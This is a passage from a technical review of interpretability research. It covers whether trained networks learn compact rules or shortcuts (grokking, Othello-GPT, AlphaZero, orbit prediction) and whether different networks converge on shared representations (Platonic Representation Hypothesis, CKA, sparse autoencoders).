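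Nayebi's memory theorem implies that an agent that cannot tell the two histories apart has an average regret of at least one third here. An agent that does better must therefore remember something that distinguishes them. The earlier result showed only that causal states are sufficient for prediction, whereas this theorem gives a minimum regret for merging them, provided the agent is tested on the difference.

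Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that are placed in one of several environments and have to work out which one. If two environments call for different actions at the same place, an agent that performs nearly optimally in both must arrive there with a different memory in each. The paper also proves that if an agent's memory contains enough information to value goals that test one-step predictions, that memory determines the local transition probabilities. This result is less surprising, because an agent that can value those goals can already make the predictions.

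The experiment uses ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm to enter, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. After training the agents, the researchers tried to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the actions were swapped and where its next move from the fork would take it.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy in detecting a swap, later visits to the fork | Error in predicting the next position | Same error without using the agent's activity |
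|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Remembers a three-step window | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by guessing. It did worse because it received contradictory training signals at the fork and often failed to commit to either arm. A recurrent network that received the answer as an input succeeded only 78% of the time, so the other recurrent agents probably failed because they were hard to train rather than because they lacked information.

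On the first visit to the fork, no agent's activity revealed whether the actions were swapped, because nothing in the corridor depends on it. An agent has to try an arm to find out, so no agent in ForkWorld can strictly meet the theorem's standard of near-optimality, which compares an agent with one that knows the environment from the start. The experiment therefore illustrates the principle but does not test the theorem.

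### When two agents must draw the same distinctions

Nayebi also gives conditions under which success forces two agents to organise their memories in the same way. Choose a margin γ between 0 and ½. For each history, record the bet that every test calls for: yes if the chance is at least ½ + γ, no if it is at most ½ − γ, and blank if it lies between. Call this record the history's profile. The two agents' memories are then the same, up to relabelling, under three conditions:

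1. Both agents' regret approaches zero on the same set of tests and histories.
2. Neither agent distinguishes between histories with the same profile.
3. For any two histories with different profiles, some tests that actually come up call for opposite, confident bets.

Low regret prevents an agent from merging histories with different profiles, and the second condition prevents it from separating histories with the same profile. Each agent therefore has exactly one memory state for each profile. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about Alice and Bob, agreement comes from redundancy in the observations. Here it comes from shared tasks and memories with no unnecessary states, so the agents can agree on a distinction that no single observation reveals, such as whether a run of 1s has even or odd length.

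Success alone doesn't guarantee the second condition. An agent can have zero regret and still remember every irrelevant pixel it has seen, just as Conant and Ashby's optimal regulators could be needlessly complex. A limit on memory could remove the excess, but the result would then depend partly on compression. If Alice compresses and Bob doesn't, the argument still shows that Bob's memory determines Alice's, since he has to keep every distinction she does.

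The tests determine what both agents have to remember. If every test concerns whether a motionless block is in the left half of the screen, neither agent needs to remember its row. Rare tests also have little effect on the average score. Another of Nayebi's results limits how often an agent can merge histories that a group of tests separates. If that group makes up only 1% of all tests, the limit is 100 times looser than if there were no other tests. Two agents with the same good average score can therefore remember different things about rare situations.

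Nayebi calls this result "informational modularity". The agent must keep the information that each group of tests needs, but it need not store that information in separate parts. The convergence result doesn't determine internal organisation either, since it treats a memory that stores a row and a column as equivalent to one that stores a single scrambled number encoding both.

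## Do trained networks learn compact rules or collections of shortcuts?

The theorems about competent agents don't distinguish a compact rule from a memorised table. To find out which a trained network has learned, researchers have to examine its activations, alter them, or give the network a new task.

### Testing for an internal concept

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a concept from another network's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of those activations. A network can't add information about its input, so a probe measures how accessible the information has become. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore also ran their probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, and only accuracy above both of these baselines is due to training.

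An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose a layer has 49 units, one for each position of the block on the 8×8 screen. A weighted sum of these units can reproduce any labelling of the positions, so a linear probe will decode "row", "shift" and every scrambled numbering equally well.

Researchers can use an intervention to test whether a network uses a concept. They alter the activations as if the concept had a different value, then check whether the output changes to match. If it does, those activations help produce the output, at least in the cases tried. But the network may have another mechanism for other cases, such as a separate detector for blocks near the edge. The altered activations may also be ones that no real input would produce.

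A transfer task tests whether the network uses the concept when it learns something new. Researchers briefly train (fine-tune) the network on a few examples of a problem whose answers depend on the concept, then see how it handles new cases. Failure is hard to interpret because the network may contain the concept but not have used it during fine-tuning. As with probes, researchers also have to guess the concept beforehand.

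### Adding on a clock with 97 hours

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 80 + 23 = 103 wraps around to 6. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), networks received the answers for 1,882 of these pairs, a fifth of the total, and had to predict the rest. The rule for modular addition gives every answer correctly and is far shorter than the list of 1,882 answers, which takes about 12,400 bits to memorise (6.6 per answer). A network that only memorises the list has to guess the remaining answers and gets about one in 97 right.

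In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues found that small transformers often memorise first and generalise much later, which they called grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical run on division modulo 97. The transformer fitted its training pairs within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% after about 79,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the time taken to generalise divided by the time taken to fit the training data, which is at least about 79 here.

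In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a transformer that had learned modular addition. As *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) recounts, such networks place the numbers on a circle and turn addition into rotation. Let w = 2πk/97, where the whole number k is called the frequency. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

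cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The right answer scores 1 and all others score less. Cosines repeat after a full turn, so the circuit doesn't need to subtract 97. With k = 1, the neighbouring answer scores 0.998, and a little noise could put it ahead. With k = 10, that neighbour scores only 0.80. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then 29 hours away, but they score −0.30 with k = 1. Networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. The same few waves work for all 9,409 pairs, so they qualify as concepts.

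The network changes gradually before its accuracy jumps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the researchers measured this by disabling the components of the rotation circuit to see how well memorisation did alone, then disabling everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. The network first memorises. The circuit then forms while test accuracy is still poor, and accuracy rises as the network loses what it had memorised. Sheppard and colleagues' transformer developed similarly, with faint versions of its final patterns visible long before it generalised.

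*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) uses weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, to explain why a network moves on from a memorised solution that already fits. If memorising takes much larger weights than the rule does, weight decay eventually pushes the network towards the rule. The time this takes grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes. Modular multiplication needed larger weights to memorise than addition did, and its delay was about 3.5 times as long (3,320 steps against 960). All 20 multiplication runs grokked. Networks did not grok on sparse parity, a task that asks whether an odd number of a few chosen bits are 1. The theory's explanation is that this task has no memorising solution with much larger weights than the rule.

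Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Sheppard and colleagues cite experiments in which networks grokked without it, and one in which they grokked while their weights were growing.

### A board that the network never saw

The rule for addition fits on one line. The board game Othello is a harder case because the network has to track 64 squares. A player who traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs, so a square can change colour many times.

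Kenneth Li and colleagues started this line of work with *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal next moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. A non-linear probe could read the board state from the network's activations with high accuracy, although linear probes did poorly. In certain situations, changing the activations to match an altered board changed the network's predicted moves to fit that board.

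In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. The network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a probe for "black" would have to reverse its output at every move, which no weighted sum can do. Linear probes worked with the right labels. Interventions also became simpler. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, pushing the activations for an empty square in the direction of "mine" is enough to make the network predict moves as if the player had a disc there.

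Later experiments found representations of the Othello board in many other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled boards.

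Othello-GPT may have both a compact description of the board and a large collection of shortcuts that maintain it. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its description of the board and then finds legal moves, and some of its neurons follow simple rules about particular patterns of squares. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues described these computations as a "bag of heuristics". Nanda and colleagues also saw hints that the network uses several circuits to find legal moves near the end of the game.

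### Beliefs in the shape of a fractal

In Othello the moves determine the board, but an observer of a hidden Markov process can at best maintain a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state. Such a process moves at random between its hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer maintains a belief state, using a process called Mess3 that has three hidden states. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points that an observer can reach form a fractal.

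The transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. The match improved as the network's predictions improved. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the geometry also occurs in recurrent networks, and explains how a transformer's attention builds it from earlier symbols.

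In Mess3, the correct odds for the next symbol determine the belief, so any accurate predictor contains the information needed to recover it. The discovery is the form this information takes in the network. The network could have stored a separate response to each recent string of symbols, but its activations instead lay on a plane that preserved the distances between beliefs up to a linear map. Because this evidence comes from probes, it supports the claim that the network represents belief states more strongly than the claim that it uses them.

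### Chess concepts without human teachers

AlphaZero learned only from self-play, so it cannot have acquired concepts from humans through its training data. McGrath and colleagues probed its network for 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops, and for parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They probed the network on positions from 100,000 human games.

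Many of these concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly from block to block through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks, then stayed level. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe for Stockfish's overall score favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, which suggests that the activations already reflected the next move. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network and then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger, so AlphaZero did not simply converge on human formulas. McGrath and colleagues note that their method shows correlation, not causation.

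Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones, and looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

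at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a weaker one. Of all such directions they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to involve few activations. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI to play similar positions, and if it contained information that was absent from human games.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and attempted a new set. In the study's 2023 preprint, the share of each player's answers that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, so if the three stages were of equal length, the gains amount to five, three, two and one puzzles. Practice may explain some of the improvement,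 since the study compared each player with their own earlier answers. Still, memorising the answer to one puzzle would not have helped with the next, so the improvement is some evidence that AlphaZero's concepts are reusable. Because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach, we can't tell how much of AlphaZero's skill consists of such concepts.

Results differed for another strong chess network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that their best probes recognised human concepts with about 80–85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. When they tested Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game, the accuracy of a probe for knight outposts (secure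 advanced squares for a knight) fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The probe results alone don't establish this, because a probe trained only on standard positions may itself fail on unfamiliar ones, and there were only 40 Chess960 positions per concept. The network's play is better evidence. Its rating falls from 2750 in standard chess to closer to amateur level in Chess960, even though the pieces move the same way.

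### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a case where a compact rule certainly exists. They simulated ten million sequences of planets in orbit and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each next position. It did so with an R² above 0.9999. Every orbit followed from Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

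They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, but its predictions were poor. They searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The task was feasible, because the search found Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted from the two most similar training cases.

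Their more general test, the inductive-bias probe, fine-tunes a network on many small invented datasets whose answers depend only on the true state. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board ("consistency"), and should often give different labels to different boards ("separation"). A score of 0 means the network is uninformative, and 1 is perfect. The table compares networks that started from random weights with networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves. The last column covers a more natural transfer task, judging which colour has more discs.

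| Network | Consistency, untrained → trained | Separation, untrained → trained | Accuracy on disc majority, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.79 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.96 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.94 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.97 |

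Separation is a questionable measure here because a network that stores the board square by square, which is exactly the compact representation, will tend to treat two boards alike if they differ in one square. Imperfect consistency is harder to dismiss, and learning Othello did not improve the transformer's consistency. Yet the same training raised its accuracy on disc majority from 75% to 96%, so it had learned something about the board that it could use on another task. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores adapt better to new tasks, but the RNN had the best separation after training and the worst accuracy on disc majority.

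The networks' errors suggest that they tended to group boards by which moves were legal. The transformer's separation was only 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, against 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. A Mamba network that had to draw the board often drew a wrong one with the right legal moves. This is close to the grouping that a transformer's training task rewards, because a transformer rereads all the moves at every step and never has to carry the full board forward. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, even though they do have to carry the board forward.

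Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the orbits from five solar systems, with the size of the force given at ten of the 450 time steps, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The models had no fine-tuning, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so this result doesn't support conclusions about language models in late 2026.

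### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the form of the data, which left the network without reliable distances and so made a law about distance hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn which were close together. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

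Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training to make it less sensitive to its own small errors. With these changes, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best networks that used binned coordinates. The number of past positions it received as input affected what else it learned.

| Positions visible to the network | R² for reading out the force | R² for reading out the ellipse |
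|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one. With a hundred positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Johannes Kepler did, and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse gave better predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater resistance to noise.

The network that could see more of the past had therefore found a compact rule, though not the one the researchers wanted. An ellipse takes only a few numbers to describe, and for one planet around a fixed sun it gives the same orbits as the law of gravity. The two rules give different predictions only in new situations, such as when a second star passes by. This is the same problem as with programs A and B, and in this case how much of the past the network could see determined which rule it used.

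Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and simulated a single planet around a sun of constant mass, so they haven't shown that the network with two positions would pass Vafa and colleagues' transfer test. Its nearly perfect score for force is also less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step, the force is almost proportional to

r(t+1) − 2r(t) + r(t−1)

which is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its own prediction.

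### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved the first by repeatedly choosing images they liked and breeding variants of them. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent, the standard method, to copy the finished picture.

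Because the input is a position, the activity of a single unit can be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and 24 distinct patterns are enough to build the whole skull. None of the 12 layers before the copy's output represents the two sides as symmetric. Changing one weight in the evolved network may make the skull open its mouth or wink, while every such change in the copy distorts the picture.

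Because the copy might contain the same patterns in a mixed form that individual units would not show, Kumar and colleagues also looked along the directions in which the activations varied most, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked fractured, and the evolved network still varied in meaningful ways.

A more serious limitation is that training did not require the copy to find a general rule. The copy was given the correct colour of every pixel, so there were no new cases on which memorising could fail. The evolved network descended from a long series of images that people had selected, and this selection may have favoured networks that could be altered without ruining the image.

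For language models, the paper's evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models, but argue that these models may still be fractured inside, as the skull shows is possible. They may be right, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and only studies of the networks' internal workings can test it.

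### Conditions that favour the compact rule

The amount of training data matters because memorising takes more bits with each added example, while a rule stays the same size. Memorising a fifth of the 97-hour addition table would take about 12,400 bits, and memorising half would take about 31,000. In line with this, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports that networks trained on a larger share of the table generalise without the usual delay.

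Changing the objective can have a large effect too. Sheppard and colleagues rewarded compression directly by adding a second network that squeezes the first one's activations through a narrow bottleneck and tries to rebuild them. The first network has to solve its task while keeping its activations easy to rebuild. To keep up the pressure, the second network learns only from the activations that it already rebuilds best. On division modulo 97, with weight decay, this cut the median number of training steps before the network generalised by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, the factor was over 100. (These counts ignore the extra computing that the second network needs.)

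Networks generalised sooner when the researchers changed the pressure to compress, which is better evidence that compression helps generalisation than a correlation between the two would be. The researchers also applied the method to a network that draws a Picbreeder butterfly, and its internal patterns became visibly more regular. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that such regularity might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Gradient descent with a different objective can apparently produce at least some of it, though the evidence for the butterfly is a comparison by eye.

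A network's wiring also affects what it learns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved connections of a Picbreeder network, randomised the other weights and trained it by gradient descent. The network developed partly symmetric patterns. In another experiment, repeatedly removing duplicate units cut a dense network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns more orderly. Three standard pruning methods left the same number of weights but produced networks that scored zero on the paper's measure of organisation, so small size alone was not enough. For each picture, the score was highest at a particular depth and fell in shallower and deeper networks. But the measure counts the weights that researchers can alter slightly while an AI model still recognises the picture. A weight with no effect would also count,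 so the score partly reflects robustness.

Networks that have learned the same general rule may store it differently. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with several learning rules, the procedures that decide how much each neuron's weights change. Some learning rules concentrated the same wave-based computation in a small group of neurons, while others spread it across nearly the whole layer, with little variation between random seeds. Applying one of these learning rules after a network had grokked redistributed the weights of its finished circuit without changing its test accuracy.

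## Do different networks converge on the same concepts?

Networks that store the same rule in different neurons may still represent the same inputs as similar. Researchers therefore usually compare networks by how similar each network's activations are for different inputs, rather than by single neurons. For example, they might check whether a network's activations for a beach are closer to those for a harbour than to those for a kitchen. Two networks are aligned to the extent that their patterns of similarity match.

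In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world.

Huh and colleagues studied models that are now old. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks represented images more similarly to one another. The researchers also gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models, and the captions to language models trained only on text. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images. But the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that means strong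 alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

They suggested several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved convergence in an idealised world. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

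log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, images and captions have the same co-occurrence statistics, so both learners end up with the same similarities. Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

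### Two measures of similarity

The score of 0.16 is based on shared nearest neighbours. For each of n inputs, we list the k other inputs whose activations are closest in network A, and do the same for network B. The score is the average share of inputs that appear on both lists:

(1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Huh and colleagues used k = 10. If the networks have nothing in common, B's ten neighbours are a random choice from the other 1,023 inputs, and each has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on A's list. The expected score is then k/(n−1), or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of the ten neighbours match on average, compared with 0.1 by chance.

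Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how similar the inputs are. For each network, we make a table K whose entry K_ij is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, then centre it by removing the row and column averages. CKA treats the two centred tables as long vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = Σ K^A_ij K^B_ij / √[Σ (K^A_ij)² · Σ (K^B_ij)²]

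It equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

The measures can give different results. Suppose network A places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and network B places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Each input's neighbours, sorted by distance, come in the same order in both networks, so the neighbour score is a perfect 1 for any k, but the CKA is only 0.90.

### Why larger networks can look more alike

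Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can raise its similarity scores even when there is nothing to find. One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer. In a wide network, most inputs can be nearly perpendicular to each other, so the largest entries in the table are on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Two such tables look alike however we pair the inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA for a random pairing as

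√(d_A d_B) / (n − 1)

where d is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks score about 0.10 if both have an effective dimension of 100, and 0.29 if both have 300. The chance level for shared neighbours doesn't depend on width.

Depth also raises scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 comparisons. Even with only 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them exceeds a level that a single unrelated pair exceeds 5% of the time. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than 768.)

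To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small network scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the apparent advantage of the large network disappears.

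Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart they were. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

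### Do the neighbourhoods survive a larger test?

In a collection of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but they may not be very close. A photograph of a car might have a bus among its neighbours only because the collection has no better match. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a larger collection, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

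The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items. Scores between two vision models or between two language models also stayed at 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude from these results that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved alignment, but only up to 100–250 words. With a million image–text pairs and k = 10, better language models no longer aligned better with vision models.

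Shi and colleagues reply that keeping k fixed makes the test finer in a larger collection, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. In their own test, each doubling of the collection reduced the score by about a third for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and under 1% for two language models that differed only in their random seed. The score would halve for unrelated networks. So a finer test doesn't necessarily lower the score. This is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, because the score fell most between models that learned from different kinds of data.

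### Which criterion counts as convergence?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two networks' minimum spanning trees share, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

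This global measure also rose with model ability, even after the shuffling correction. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree on its length:

exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. With τ = 1, a link that is 10% longer in one network still counts for 0.91, but with τ = 0.01 it counts for less than 0.0001. As the comparison became stricter, alignment weakened and increased less with network ability, both locally and globally. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, at every scale, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

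The tree captures less global structure than it appears to. Shi and colleagues point out that it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs they tested, about 88% of the shared links were of this kind, so the measure mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The other links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size was established.

They also question how Gröger and colleagues tested CKA. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends on the layer with the largest effective dimension, and in some model families this threshold grows faster than the score. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with vision models.

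| Language-model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families. However, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

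They also found that the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed without a step Huh and colleagues had used, which was to limit extreme activations before comparing networks. The trend went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. This is a problem for everyone in the dispute. If a routine choice can determine whether larger models look more or less alike, a rising trend is weak evidence that they are heading towards a common end point.

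Shi and colleagues attribute the wider disagreement to some criteria being stricter than others. Networks that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours while disagreeing on distances. The Platonic hypothesis is that networks come to agree on distances, but its main evidence is about neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that two contrastive learners with different objectives can agree on the order of all distances while one stretches them relative to the other, as in the example of four inputs on a line. Real vision and language models differ by more than such stretching, since allowing any stretching that preserves order explained only about 0.1% more of their mismatch than linear rescaling did.

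### Shared attributes

To explain why networks would agree on neighbours but not on distances, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that each input has a small set of attributes, and that a network represents the input as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. Different networks may use different directions, but if the directions within each network are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share.

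Suppose every input has 50 attributes with equal weight. In any such network, two inputs that share 20 attributes have a similarity of about 20/50 = 0.4, and two that share none have a similarity near zero. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every network, but the exact distances vary because one network may give more weight to colour and another to shape.

In support of this account, Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse attributes extracted from the activations were typically more similar across models than the activations themselves. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, as we would expect if part of the remaining disagreement is noise from limited data. But the attributes need not come directly from the world. Two networks could share them because people mention the same attributes in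 captions.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

The attributes in that experiment came from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector h from a few directions in a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists the strength of each feature, and the function σ keeps the strengths non-negative and sets most of them to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a penalty for using too many features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and researchers interpret the feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

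If these features are the network's own concepts, another autoencoder trained on the same network should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For the language model Llama 3 8B, the two autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. The overlap tended to be greater for smaller models and smaller autoencoders.

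Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Part of the difference from Llama 3 may come from the test, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 between decoder directions (W_dec) is a fairly loose standard. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter test, which also compares encoder directions (W_enc) and requires both comparisons to match a feature to the same partner.

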